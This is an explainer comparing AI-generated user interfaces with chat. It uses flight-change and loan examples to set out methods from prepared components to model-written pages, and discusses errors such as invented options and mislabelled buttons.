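# Generated interfaces or chat: whether AI agents should build their own software screens, and what that means for safety

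## What a generated interface is

A generative user interface, or generative UI, is a user interface that an AI model produces, wholly or in part, for a particular request. For example, if someone asks an assistant to compare three mortgages, it might reply with a small page that has a slider for the interest rate instead of three paragraphs of text. If the page has working controls and its own logic, so that moving the slider recalculates the payments, it is a generated application. A formatted table or a picture of a chart is not a generated application.

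Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?*, a vendor's explainer, defines a generated interface as one in which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) arranges the layout, charts and ready-made components, such as buttons, tables and date pickers, while the user waits. It contrasts this with ordinary software, in which a developer decides in advance what every screen can look like. Another alternative is a chat, in which the model answers in text.

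### Chat and graphical interfaces

In a chat, the user types a message, the model processes the conversation so far, and its reply appears underneath. A message and its reply make up an exchange. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a linear request-response format. Each reply pushes the earlier ones up the screen, so a condition the user set eight messages ago may be out of sight but still apply. The user can ask for anything, in any order, without learning how the program works, but an empty text box doesn't show what the program can do.

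An AI agent is a model that its makers have connected to other programs, so it can do things that a text-only model cannot, such as change a booking. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to fetch data or do something. A tool call to an airline's system needs exact values, such as a booking number and a date, but people rarely talk that way. Much of the dispute over interfaces is about how best to get from a person's sentence to those values.

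A graphical interface shows the available options as things to click, drag or fill in. It also keeps part of the state visible, meaning the data that an application or service holds at a given moment, such as a booking record. And it allows direct manipulation, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's term for a style of software that some users in the early 1980s loved. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman described talking with these users and looking for what their favourite programs had in common. He found that the object of interest stayed visible, and that actions were quick, came in small steps and could be undone. Users worked on the object itself and didn't have to memorise a command language.

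Shneiderman's favourite example was driving. A driver who wants to go left turns the wheel left, sees the road swing round and corrects. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing a command to turn left by 30 degrees, then another to find out where the car was. He also cited a finding by Roberts that people took about half as long with editors that showed a full page of text as with editors that showed one line. The usability specialist Nielsen (2023), in *Direct Manipulation*, counts precision and accessibility among the weak points of direct manipulation. It is hard, for example, to drag a slider to exactly 14:35.

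Only half of Shneiderman's complaint applies to chat. Chat has no syntax to learn, so users don't have to worry about mistyping a command. But a traveller who has changed three things about a trip by message still has to send another message to see the updated itinerary.

### Changing a flight

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move Friday's flight to next week. A friend would understand the request, but the agent cannot carry it out without knowing the new date, the departure window, the seat, and how to pay the fare difference.

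In a chat, the agent asks which day the traveller wants. The traveller answers Tuesday, and the agent asks whether they prefer morning or evening. It then asks about the seat, gives the price difference with a choice of card or voucher, and sends a summary for the traveller to approve. This takes six exchanges if every question gets its own message.

With a generated form, the agent first looks up the booking and next week's flights. It then shows a page with the current booking at the top, the days that still have seats, the departure windows, a seat map, the fare difference and a payment choice. The traveller sets four controls and presses one button, so the whole task takes two exchanges with the agent.

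This comparison slightly overstates the form's advantage, since a competent agent could ask for all four details at once and the traveller could answer in a line. But the details depend on each other. The date determines the departures, and the departure determines which seats are free and what the change costs. Hardly anyone can say how they would like to pay a difference before knowing whether it is $15 or $300. In text, each such dependency requires either another exchange or a long list of combinations. On a page with its own logic, choosing Tuesday updates everything else immediately. Shneiderman described the same behaviour in Visicalc, an early spreadsheet program, where changing one figure updated every figure that depended on it. However, if the model wrote that logic for this one request, no person has read it before the traveller relies on it.

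Enthusiasts for generated interfaces or for chat tend to forget a third option, the page for changing bookings that the airline very probably has already. That page can't take account of the Tuesday noon meeting the traveller mentioned to the agent ten minutes ago, but many thousands of customers have used it and found its bugs.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research and the BIRD Team, opens with a similar example, a flight booking done once in text and once in a generated form. The goals in its test tasks include changing an existing booking. The requests leave out two or three details, besides the internal record numbers, in tasks of moderate ambiguity, and four or five in tasks of high ambiguity. The traveller's request is hard by that scale.

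### Displaying, collecting and acting

People who argue about generated interfaces often mix up three questions: whether a generated screen displays information better than text, whether it collects the user's wishes better, and whether it should be able to change something outside itself when somebody presses a button. Good evidence on one question may be little help in answering another. For example, a study in which people prefer an animated diagram to an essay doesn't help us decide whether a generated button should charge a credit card.

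GenUI-Harness, the system in *When Interfaces Speak*, shows that the three can be separated in practice. One agent gathers the relevant records through read-only tool calls. A second agent uses those records to write the code of a page, with the known details filled in and controls for whatever only the user can decide. When the user submits the page, it doesn't change the database itself but sends the values back to the first agent as plain data. That agent can run further lookups to check the values, and then it makes the tool call that changes the database.

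Display carries the smallest risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the example of a Google search about the solar system that produces a model of planets circling the sun. If the orbits are wrong, the viewer comes away with a false belief, as could happen with a paragraph of text. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, written in the 1980s, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman praised such systems for ruling out certain errors, since a user "can't point at a nonexistent object". Generated interfaces lack this protection, because a language model can show a 9:40 departure that the airline does not operate, complete with a price and a button. GenUI-Harness guards against this by taking its options from retrieved records.

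When a screen collects a user's preferences, the danger is that it leaves something out or assumes something. A traveller who would have typed "only if the difference is under $50" may find no field for that condition, so the agent never receives it. If the screen preselects a seat with a surcharge, the traveller will submit that choice unless they notice it. The submission then looks complete but doesn't match what the traveller wanted. The booking hasn't changed yet, however, so a check before the tool call can catch the mistake.

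That margin disappears once the screen can act. An August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes a feature that lists free restaurant tables in the conversation and books a table when the user selects a time. OpenAI does not describe the list as model-generated, and it may well be a hand-built component, but it shows that a single selection can commit the user to an option. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of applications that agents create and then keep running, points out that a convincing first screen may have no working link to the service behind it, and that a call to the service can succeed and still affect the wrong record. In the second case, the traveller would see a confirmation even though the airline had moved the return flight instead.

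Agents also act from chats, so the question a generated interface raises about acting is what happens between the person's decision and the tool call. In a chat, the model has to interpret the traveller's "yes, go ahead" before it makes the call, so it may misunderstand, but it may also notice a problem. A button can trigger the call directly, in which case the code behind the button determines what happens, regardless of its label.

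Shneiderman's principles are less reassuring here than they seem, because they depend heavily on reversible actions. His user who opens the wrong office on a floor plan can back out and try another, but a traveller who gives up a seat on a full Friday flight may not get it back. He did admire one system with serious consequences, a Honeywell control screen that let the operator of a refinery or power plant reset valves with a few button presses. But people had designed that screen for that job beforehand, and the operator saw the same one every day.

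### From designed screens to model-written code

The debate over whether to use computers by pointing or by talking is older than language models. In *Direct manipulation*, a short piece in a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts called natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect". They expected direct manipulation to spread and computers to get better at handling language, and were curious how users would come to prefer thinking about their computers. For a long time, computers understood language too poorly for a fair comparison.

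Designers meanwhile kept giving every user more or less the same screen. In 2004, Krzysztof Gajos and Daniel Weld presented an alternative, a program called SUPPLE that started from a list of the functions an application had to offer. It estimated how much effort each possible control would require from a user on a given device, then searched for the arrangement that fitted the screen with the lowest total effort. In later work with Jacob Wobbrock, they measured how well individual people, including people with motor impairments, could point and drag, and had the program compute an interface to suit each of them. Both *LiveUIBench* and *When Interfaces Speak* cite Gajos's work as a forerunner of their own.

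A developer had to specify SUPPLE's functions in advance, so it could choose a slider over a menu but could not decide that the user needed a fare calculator. Language models that write working code removed that restriction. In a published note, *AI-generated UIs*, the researcher Matuschak (2023) observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could build and revise simple graphical applications from a description in words. Matuschak called the results primitive and wondered whether people would one day make interfaces for a passing need as commonly as they open apps designed by experts. Two years later, Chen and colleagues built a system that could take a question about how to learn the piano and return a practice tool that responds to the player.

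SUPPLE had an explicit measure of a good interface, the user's estimated effort, which anyone could inspect and dispute. When a language model writes a page in one go, there is no such measure to explain why the page looks as it does.

Generated interfaces now reach ordinary users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the 7 October launch of Intelligent UI, which mixes text with visuals and working tools. It launched on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, with the Free and Go plans to follow from the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* reports that Google has begun to put custom layouts and interactive tools into AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its ordinary search results.

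Opinion on where this should lead falls into three camps. The first wants generated applications to become the normal way for an agent to respond. Google Cloud leans towards this view when it calls a complete interactive experience the natural interface for a capable model. The second would keep chat or fixed screens as the norm and generate an interface only where there is a special reason. Google Cloud's guide for developers also partly supports this view. It reserves generated interfaces for exploring data and answering complex queries, and assigns traditional ones "core workflows and settings", which for an airline would include changing a flight.

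The remaining camp would let the model choose the format each time, as ChatGPT now does, with plain text where a simple answer works best. This compromise may turn out to be right, but the traveller can't know beforehand whether the next request will bring up a sentence or a form, and the model can misjudge which one the task calls for.

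## How a model builds an interface, step by step

A language model can only write text, so a second program, called the host (a chat application, for example), turns that text into a screen. Developers choose how much of the interface the model writes. It may write only the name of a ready-made form and a few values to put in it, or it may write the entire screen and then write a new one after every click.

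The choice also affects how long the user waits. A model writes its output piece by piece, so a line of thirty words is ready much sooner than a web page of several thousand.

### Filling in a prepared component

In the most constrained method, developers build complete components beforehand. They give the model a list of these, with a short description of each and the values it needs. An airline's developers might build one for changing a flight, with a date picker, a list of departures, a seat map, the fare difference and a payment choice. When the traveller asks to move Friday's flight to next week, the model compares the request with the descriptions, picks this component and writes a line such as:

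```
change_flight(booking = "K7R2QM", earliest = "Monday", latest = "Friday")
```

The host finds the component by its name, passes it the three values and draws it. The airline's developers wrote all the logic, including the rule that a new date brings up new departures, and they could test it before any traveller saw it.

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "Templated UI" and places it midway between formatted text and pages that the model writes itself. The flashcards that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2026 behave similarly. Whatever the subject, the user taps a card to flip it, marks it as known or not known, and can shuffle the deck, and only the words on the cards change. OpenAI doesn't describe how the feature works internally, but nothing about it requires a new interface for each topic.

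Developers still have to decide which values the model supplies. If the model supplies only the booking number and the component fetches the departures from the airline, the model can't invent a flight, but it could still supply the wrong booking number if the traveller has two bookings.

The drawback is that the component can show only the kinds of information its developer planned for. The traveller has a meeting at noon on Tuesday. If the developer didn't allow for such details, the model can mention the meeting in the text above the form, but it can't mark the departures that clash with it.

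### Describing a screen for the host to draw

A declarative interface gives the model more freedom. The model describes a screen as data, listing its parts and what they contain. The host then draws the screen using a component catalogue, the list of components it allows a model to use. These components are usually smaller than a whole flight-change form. One might be a line of text, a button, a date picker, or a column that holds other parts. The model can combine them into a screen that nobody designed, but no code written by the model runs.

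A2UI is an open format for descriptions of this kind. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) describes the goal as an interface that is "safe like data, but expressive like code". The format addresses cases where the agent doing the work belongs to another organisation. For example, the traveller's assistant might pass the request to an agent that the airline runs on its own servers. That agent can only send messages to the traveller's chat application and has no access to its screen.

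A2UI messages use JSON, a common text format that stores data in named fields. Here is a simplified message in the same style, with field names chosen for readability and not taken from the A2UI specification:

```
{
  "components": [
    {"id": "form", "type": "Column",
     "children": ["title", "day", "pay", "send"]},
    {"id": "title", "type": "Text",
     "text": "Move your Friday flight"},
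    {"id": "day", "type": "Choice", "label": "New date",
     "options": "/days", "value": "/choice/day"},
    {"id": "pay", "type": "Choice", "label": "Pay the difference by",
     "options": "/payments", "value": "/choice/pay"},
    {"id": "send", "type": "Button", "label": "Review change",
     "action": "submit_choice"}
  ],
  "data": {
    "days": ["Tuesday", "Thursday"],
    "payments": ["Card", "Voucher"],
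    "choice": {"day": "", "pay": ""}
  }
}
```

The `components` field lists the parts of the screen. Each part has an `id`, so the rest of the message can refer to it, and a `type`, which must match an entry in the host's catalogue. If the agent asks for a type the catalogue lacks, the host cannot draw it. The `children` field places four of the parts in a column, in that order. The `text` and `label` fields hold the words the traveller reads. The departure window and the seat would each need an entry like the one for the date.

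The `data` field holds the values separately from the parts that display them. The date picker's `options` field contains `/days`, the address within `data` where the host finds Tuesday and Thursday. The `value` field gives the address where the host records the traveller's choice. When the traveller presses the button, the host sends the agent a message containing the name in the `action` field and the traveller's choices. Because the label and the action are separate fields, an agent could mistakenly label a button "Review change" when its action books the flight.

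Google's format also uses a flat list of components that refer to one another by `id`, instead of nesting them as a web page's code does. This makes it easier for a model to write the screen bit by bit. The host can draw the title and the date picker while the model is still working on the payment choice. The agent can also change one part later without resending the others. If Tuesday's fare goes up, for example, the agent sends the new number and the host updates the display.

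Because the host draws the interface, the same message can produce one kind of button in a web browser and another in a phone app. The traveller gets the chat application's usual controls and accessibility features. The airline's agent has less influence over how its form looks, which Google acknowledges is the trade-off for a consistent appearance.

The four missing details of the flight change are awkward for this method because they depend on one another. The message above contains no logic, so it can't work out which departures leave on Tuesday. The host could report the traveller's choice to the agent and wait for a new list, but then the traveller would have to wait after every change of date. Alternatively, the host's developers could add a larger component to the catalogue that filters departures by date. A2UI allows such custom components, and Google's demonstrations include an interactive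 chart and a map. If an airline's app added a complete flight-change form, the model would again just fill in a prepared component. The model therefore designs less of the interface when the catalogue's components are larger.

In another Google demonstration, a landscaping customer uploads a photograph, and a remote agent uses the company's Gemini model to interpret it and compose a form for that customer's needs. Developers can prepare the text fields and menus that such forms use, though not a form for every garden.

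According to *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026), the research system Jelly first generates a data model for the user's task, then builds the interface around it and lets the user reshape the result by typing or by direct manipulation. For the flight change, the data model might consist of flights, seats and payment methods, each with its own properties. A traveller who wanted to see the Tuesday meeting next to the flights could ask for appointments to be added to the model, and the interface would change to include them.

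### ChatGPT's Intelligent UI

OpenAI's Intelligent UI seems to combine a set of components with training in when to use them. In *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*, a Chinese news report on the launch, Yang Liang (2026) writes that OpenAI gave the model interface components that can appear gradually, along with matching tools to process them. The user therefore sees the interface take shape while the model is still writing the answer. This requires software that can draw an unfinished description, for example by displaying the first half of a form correctly and then adding the rest without disturbing it.

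OpenAI also trained the model to judge how to arrange information and whether a question calls for something interactive or just text. If the model judges well, a traveller who asks what time Friday's flight leaves gets a sentence, and one who asks to move the flight gets a form. Yang describes a recipe with a cooking schedule beside it, and a road-trip plan that puts the stops on a map and marks the ones worth a detour.

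How much code the model writes is less clear. OpenAI says Intelligent UI can produce things such as calculators, bill splitters and games, which all need some logic. OpenAI doesn't explain in the release notes whether the model writes that logic for each request or assembles it from ready-made pieces. A bill splitter could easily come from a catalogue, but a game that the user has just thought up probably couldn't.

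The same release lets GPT-6 begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add more findings later. Yang reports that for questions that need a web search, the wait before the answer begins is on average 44% shorter than with the previous model, when both run at their fastest setting. If the answer is a form, the traveller may already be choosing among three Tuesday departures when a fourth, cheaper one appears.

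At launch, Intelligent UI ran on the GPT-6 Sol model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and on GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. On Enterprise accounts, availability also depended on the administrator's settings. Intelligent UI worked at the reasoning settings from Instant to Extra High, which control how much the model thinks before it answers. It did not work at the Pro setting, which used GPT-6 Astra.

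### Writing the page's code

In open-ended generation, the model writes the interface's code itself. For a web page, it writes HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance, and JavaScript for what happens when somebody clicks. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* names several commercial products that can do this, including Vercel's v0, which turns a written description into interface code, and Anthropic's Artifacts, which shows the page next to the conversation that produced it.

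For the flight change, the model might copy next week's departures, free seats and prices into the page, then write a JavaScript function that runs whenever the traveller picks a new date. The function would select that day's departures, redraw the seat map and subtract the fare already paid from the new fare. The page responds at once because it does all this without sending a message to the agent. It can also include components that no catalogue offers, such as a timeline showing each Tuesday flight against the noon meeting.

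The prices, however, date from when the model made the page. If someone else buys the last cheap seat while the traveller is thinking, the page will still show it as available unless the model also wrote code to check again.

Google began offering open-ended generation to the public in November 2025, in the Gemini app and its search engine's AI Mode. In *Generative UI*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) describe the system as the Gemini 3 Pro model with detailed instructions, access to tools, and software that repairs the output. Their paper of the same name includes a full set of instructions and a list of repairs, both from an early research prototype.

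The instructions run to about 3,000 words. They tell the model that it is an expert front-end developer (someone who builds the part of a website that users see) and that its main goal is always to build something interactive. Even a question about the time should produce a clock application. The request "ant colony" should produce a simulation with controls for the number of ants and the food sources. The team's test set includes the prompt "is 897 prime?", which needs only the answer "no". OpenAI trained its model to recognise when a plain answer is enough, whereas the prototype's instructions rule out plain answers.

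The model has to plan before it writes any code. It decides what kind of application fits the request and what the page should contain, then lists the facts and images it needs. It runs searches, often following up on the first results. Next it thinks of about a dozen features, discards the weak or unverified ones, and combines the rest. Finally, it writes the page as one complete HTML document.

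The tools supply facts and pictures. The instructions require a web search for any request about particular people, places or events, and they require the model to support every factual claim on the page with search results. To add a picture, the model writes an image address that contains a description, such as "a happy dog", and Google's server generates a matching picture when the user's browser loads the page. For a specific person or a little-known place, the model uses another address that tells the server to find a real photograph, because the image generator would probably get the details wrong. Leviathan and colleagues explain that sending results directly to the browser is more efficient. But it also means that the model finishes the page without seeing its pictures.

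Nine small programs called post-processors then edit the code. One replaces placeholders with the real keys that services such as Google Maps require. Another adds code that detects and reports errors in the user's browser. The others fix recurring mistakes: faulty JavaScript, missing or circular styling rules, punctuation that would break the HTML, citations placed in the middle of the code, misuse of the maps service, and references to icons that don't exist. These edits help the page load and run, but none of the programs checks whether a price is right or whether a formula subtracts the correct fare.

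This prototype could not have changed the traveller's flight, because it could search the web but had no connection to the airline's booking system. Its instructions also forbid controls that only appear to work, and tell the model to remove any element that has no working service behind it. If the model followed these instructions, the traveller would get a comparison of next week's flights with no button to confirm a change. In the announcement, Leviathan and colleagues list access to a wider set of services as future work.

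Follow-up requests also make the model repeat work. If the traveller types "mornings only", the model's instructions require it to modify the existing application but write out the complete page again. An A2UI agent could send a new list of departures and leave everything else alone. Rewriting the whole page may also change a part that the traveller was happy with. Under the same instructions, the page can't store data in the browser, so a half-finished form may be lost when the traveller closes the page.

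Leviathan and colleagues asked people to compare pages made with different versions of the model's instructions. They scored the versions with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side wins more often. The full instructions scored 1553, and a minimal version that covered little more than images and valid HTML scored 1496. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the full version wins about 58% of the time. When the researchers kept the technical rules but removed the opening philosophy and its examples, the score fell to 1451, below even the minimal version. This suggests that a long list of rules helps little unless the instructions also make clear what the model should build.

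The choice of model made a bigger difference. On one set of prompts, 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash had output errors. Pages from the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, had none, but Leviathan and colleagues still list occasional coding errors as a limitation of their system.

A developer can also make the pages look alike without a component catalogue. The researchers replaced the short style passage in the instructions with a longer one that specified colours and fonts, and the model applied that style throughout, even to the images and icons it requested. But the traveller may still find the payment choice at the top of the page one day and at the bottom the next.

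### Generating every screen from the last click

An open-ended page is a program that stays the same while the traveller uses it. *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a research prototype at Google in which the model instead generates each screen when the user clicks. The prototype looks like a computer desktop, with icons for a notepad, a calculator and so on.

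At every step, the model receives a fixed set of rules and a record, again in JSON, of what the user has just done. The rules, which the researchers call a "UI constitution", cover matters such as the general style and the layout of the home screen. If the user presses "Save Note" in the notepad, the record contains the button's ID and label, the type of action, the application, and the text of the note. From the rules and the record, the model writes the HTML of the next screen. The prototype displays the HTML as it arrives, so the screen seems to appear almost immediately. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because it responds quickly.

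Suppose the traveller clicks "Tuesday" to change the flight. The prototype records the click, and the model writes a screen of Tuesday departures. Clicking the 9:40 flight leads to a screen of seats, and clicking a seat leads to a payment screen. The most recent click now covers only the seat, so the model needs a longer history to take the day and time into account. The prototype can include a trace of the last several actions, and Shin and colleagues could adjust its length. A longer trace makes the next screen fit the context better, which is more useful for changing a flight than the variety a shorter trace allows.

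The same problem appears when the traveller goes back to an earlier screen. By default, the prototype generates every screen afresh, so opening the same folder twice can show different contents. The list of Tuesday departures could also change, even if the airline's timetable had not. The researchers therefore added an optional store of the screens that the model has already produced in a session. If the user returns to one of them, the prototype shows the stored copy instead of calling the model again. This keeps the departure list stable, but a stored screen is not a booking record, so if the model invented the 9:40 flight the first time, the traveller will see it again on every return.

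The model writes the HTML of each screen, but the prototype's own fixed code detects and records clicks, so in this respect the prototype leaves less to the model than an open-ended page does. The model can write the fare difference directly on the next screen instead of writing a function to calculate it. This may make mistakes harder to trace, since there is no formula to inspect.

Shin and colleagues present their work as a concept, and the practical uses they suggest are more modest than a whole operating system. When a user is comparing flights on several websites, a small panel could appear with buttons to compare prices or book directly. When someone moves a meeting in Google Calendar, the program could generate a screen with the best alternative times, based on when the other people are free. An ordinary program would still keep the calendar records, and the model would generate only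 a temporary interface for working with them.

### Receiving an interface from an outside service

The airline may prefer to supply its own screen. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and an extension called MCP Apps lets the outside service provide an interface as well. Google describes it as a consolidation of earlier work by OpenAI and a project called MCP-UI. For the flight change, the process would go roughly as follows:

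1. The airline's server offers a tool that finds possible changes to a booking. Along with the tool, it declares a resource, which is a web page with an address that begins with `ui://`.
2. The agent makes a tool call with the traveller's booking number. The server returns the available flights as data, and the host fetches the page from the declared address.
3. The host displays the page in an embedded frame, a window within the conversation that holds a separate web page. The frame is also a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what running code can read, contact or change.
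4. The host passes the flight data to the page in a message, and the page fills in its lists of dates, departures and seats.
5. When the traveller presses the button, the page sends the host a message that requests another tool call, this time to change the booking. The host can check the request, or ask the traveller to approve it, before forwarding it to the airline's server.
6. The server changes the booking and returns the result. The host passes it to the page, which shows the new itinerary.

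MCP Apps therefore specifies how an interface reaches the host, but not who or what writes it. People typically build the page in advance, in which case the traveller gets something close to the airline's usual form inside the chat, and no model-written code runs. But a service could also have a model write the page for each request and deliver it the same way.

Pages that arrive this way have to work in different hosts. OpenAI advises developers to test whether a host supports a feature, such as a pop-up window, rather than check the host's name, and to provide an alternative if the feature is missing. It also offers an optional library of buttons, cards and input controls that match ChatGPT's style, so that an outside page looks less out of place.

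Google uses the comparison with MCP Apps to argue for A2UI. In an embedded frame, the host displays a page it did not draw, which may not match the rest of the application. With a declarative message, the host draws the form with its own controls, and the traveller's assistant can easily read what the airline's agent has proposed. Google created A2UI, so it has an interest in this argument, but it is right about readability. An assistant can spot a preselected $40 seat more easily in a short list of fields than in several hundred lines of JavaScript. The airline may care more about having a seat map that works exactly as its developers intended.

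### The four methods compared

The table compares how each method would handle the flight change. A product can mix methods, for example by placing a model-written chart inside a form that the host draws from its catalogue.

| Method | Freedom | Speed | Consistency | Does model-written code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared component | Low: the model picks a finished form and supplies values | Usually the fastest, since the model writes very little | High: the same form every time | No |
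| Declarative interface | Medium: the model combines parts from the host's catalogue | Fast to appear; a new date may require another reply from the agent | Familiar controls, but the arrangement can vary | No |
| Open-ended generation | High: the model can write any page that a browser can display | Often a minute or two in Google's research system; immediate responses once the page has loaded | Stable while in use, but the next request may produce a different page | Yes, including the logic |
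| New screen after every click | Highest: the model can change anything at each step | A short wait at every click | Low, unless the system stores earlier screens | Partly: the browser displays model-written HTML, while fixed code records the clicks |

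## The case for generated applications over chat

A model takes longer to write a page than a paragraph, so advocates of generated applications have to show that the page is worth the wait. Many of them think chat was a step backwards. In *Post-Chat UI*, Pike (2025) compares chat to the terminal, the text-only screen that people typed commands into before computers had windows and icons. The terminal was powerful and flexible, but daunting and bad for selecting and manipulating things.

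OpenAI wants software to adapt to its users. In The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*, its co-founder Greg Brockman argues that people shouldn't have to learn software: "You want almost no interface, you want no product." In its announcement of Intelligent UI, quoted by Siegler (2026) in *AI as UI • The Datacenter NIMBY Problem*, the company says ChatGPT can "quickly create a tool to solve a task right in the moment". But Brockman's goal doesn't obviously favour generated applications, since someone who hands a task over completely needs no controls.

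Leviathan and colleagues at Google want people to get an interface made for their need instead of choosing from a catalogue of existing applications. They point out that explaining the microbiome to a five-year-old takes different features as well as different content than explaining it to an adult.

Several arguments favor generated applications over chat, but some of them support any good graphical interface, including one designed by a person. For example, Smashing Magazine's *When Words Cannot Describe* (2024) warns that for certain interactions, conversation can be harder to use, more expensive and less secure than a graphical interface. That may be a reason to move away from chat, but it doesn't show that a model should generate the replacement.

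### Three loan offers

Suppose someone wants to borrow $20,000 and repay it monthly over five years. A bank offers 8% interest with no fee. A credit union offers 6.5% but charges $600 at the start. An online lender offers 6% with no fee, but can change the rate after the first year. All three allow early repayment without a penalty.

The monthly payment on such a loan is

```
M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)
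```

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. For the bank, r is 0.08/12 and n is 60, so the payment is $405.53. Sixty payments come to $24,332, which makes the cost of the loan $4,332.

In a chat, the borrower asks which offer is cheapest. The model replies that the bank's loan costs $4,332, the credit union's $4,079 including the fee, and the online lender's $3,199 if its rate stays at 6%. The borrower asks what happens if that rate rises by three percentage points after a year. The online loan would then cost $4,306, so the credit union's would be cheapest. Next, the borrower asks about paying off the loan in two years, when a bonus may arrive. The model has to assume either that the three-point rise still applies or that it doesn't, and the borrower may not notice which.

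| Repaid after | Online lender's rate after year one | Bank | Credit union | Online lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | $4,332 | $4,079 | $3,199 |
| 5 years | 9% | $4,332 | $4,079 | $4,306 |
| 2 years | 6% | $2,674 | $2,760 | $1,990 |
| 2 years | 9% | $2,674 | $2,760 | $2,440 |

A generated comparison tool would show the three offers side by side, with one slider for the repayment date and another for the online lender's later rate. The costs would update as the borrower moved the sliders, and the borrower would soon see that the credit union is cheaper than the bank only if the loan runs for at least two and a half years. Over the full five years, the online loan is cheaper than the credit union's unless the online rate rises by more than about 2.4 points.

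A capable model could also work out both turning points in a chat and print the whole table in its first reply. But the borrower would see the turning points only if they thought to ask for them or the model included them unprompted.

### Recognising options instead of phrasing them

People find it easier to pick the right option from a list than to think of it and put it into words. An empty text box makes them do the latter, so a screen with labelled controls should take less effort if both lead to the same result. In the loan example, a slider marked "repay early" shows the borrower an option they might never have typed.

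*The prompt-box paradox*, by the design firm thirteen23, argues that chat confines people to their slowest way of communicating, because they read about 250 words a minute and listen at 150 but write at only 40. The firm gives no source for these figures, and the slow speed applies only to the user's messages, since the user reads the model's replies at full speed. A short typed request can also replace a lot of clicking.

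A 2022 experiment by Quynh Nguyen, Anna Sidorova and Russell Torres, cited in *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026), gives some support to the case for generated applications. It compared chatbots with menus on identical tasks. According to Reddy, people felt less autonomy with the chatbots and reported more mental effort, because they were unsure what to type. But the experiment came out before ChatGPT, and current models can handle vague wording that most chatbots of that time could not, so its results are weaker evidence about chat today.

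The experiment used ordinary menus, so its result supports fixed software at least as much as generated software. The argument may even favour fixed software. As thirteen23 concedes, people can find out what an ordinary program does by opening its menus and hovering over its buttons, whereas a generated interface has no menus to browse and may leave them unaware of what else they could do.

Generated interfaces can offer options that suit the request. A loan calculator on a bank's website is unlikely to have a setting for a bonus that may arrive in two years, but a model can add one if the borrower mentions the bonus. The borrower can then recognise only the possibilities the model included, but if those are well chosen, this is better than starting with an empty chat box.

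### Keeping the conditions in view

The most developed argument in Reddy's paper on data analysis is that people using chat can forget filters that have scrolled out of sight. An analyst who excluded a product category fifteen messages ago and limited the figures to Europe ten messages ago may draw a conclusion about the whole company from only part of its data.

The paper takes its title from the engineer David Woods, who in 1984 described operators trying to follow a large industrial process through displays that showed only a small piece of it at once. Those operators could at least learn the layout of their displays, and Reddy thinks chat is worse in this respect because every new message moves everything above it.

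Reddy expresses the problem as a formula for overload:

```
O = max(0, m − v − W)
```

Here m is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, v is the number they can see, and W is the number they can hold in mind, which Reddy puts at about four under load. The loan comparison has eight items: three offers, two assumptions and three resulting costs. Reddy assumes a pure chat shows about one item, the latest reply, so the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. The comparison tool shows all eight, so its overload is zero.

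The formula's result depends heavily on counting a whole reply as one item. If the model ends every reply with an up-to-date table of the offers, assumptions and costs, all eight items are visible in the chat too, and the overload disappears without a generated application. The formula is therefore a better description of chats that lack such a table.

Reddy also proposes that the chance of a mistake is roughly 1 − e^(−λO), where O is overload and λ would have to be measured in experiments. Taken literally, the formula implies that people with no overload make no mistakes, which can't be right. Reddy presents it as a hypothesis and says the paper's example values are illustrative, not measured.

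The theory also includes a penalty for turning structured information into a line of text. The penalty grows with the number of dimensions, d, as α(d − 1), where α is another unknown. The cost of a loan here depends on the lender, the repayment date and the later rate, so d is 3 and the penalty is 2α. This fits the experience of reading a long paragraph of "if" clauses about interest rates. But a screen has only two dimensions, and the tool with two sliders shows one combination of date and rate at a time, so the borrower has to remember the others while dragging.

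Reddy's main remedy for hidden state is a "State Rail", a sidebar that shows each active filter as a tag with a cross to remove it. The developers of a chat program could build this once for everyone, along with some of Reddy's seven other proposals, such as letting the user circle points on a chart and ask about them. So the hidden-state argument mainly supports adding a few permanent parts to chat. Generating an interface becomes useful when the state is hard to show as a row of tags, as with a seat map or three loans whose costs change over time.

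Reddy also discusses a result that favors chat. StatZ, a conversational agent for statistics, reportedly beat established graphical statistics programs on both accuracy and time, especially with novices. Reddy attributes this to the agent's expert knowledge and its suggestions of sensible next steps, which left users with less to keep in mind. In the formula, this counts as a higher v. That is a reasonable account of StatZ, but it stretches v from what is on the screen to what the user doesn't need to know. With a definition that loose, the formula can explain a win for either interface but can no longer predict which one will win.

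### Answering several questions at once

A form can replace a string of questions, as in the flight change. The person can also see how much is left to answer, and can change an early answer after seeing a later question.

This argument is as old as paper forms, and it supports the airline's own page as much as a generated one.

A generated form can ask only for what is missing. The developer of a fixed form doesn't know what the customer has just told an assistant, so the form has to allow for everybody. If the borrower has already pasted in the three offers, a generated form could skip the amounts, rates and fees and ask only when they might repay and how high a monthly payment they could afford. This advantage is specific to generated forms, or at least to software with access to the conversation. It shrinks if an agent can fill in the known fields on the lender's ordinary form.

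### Exploring without a new request

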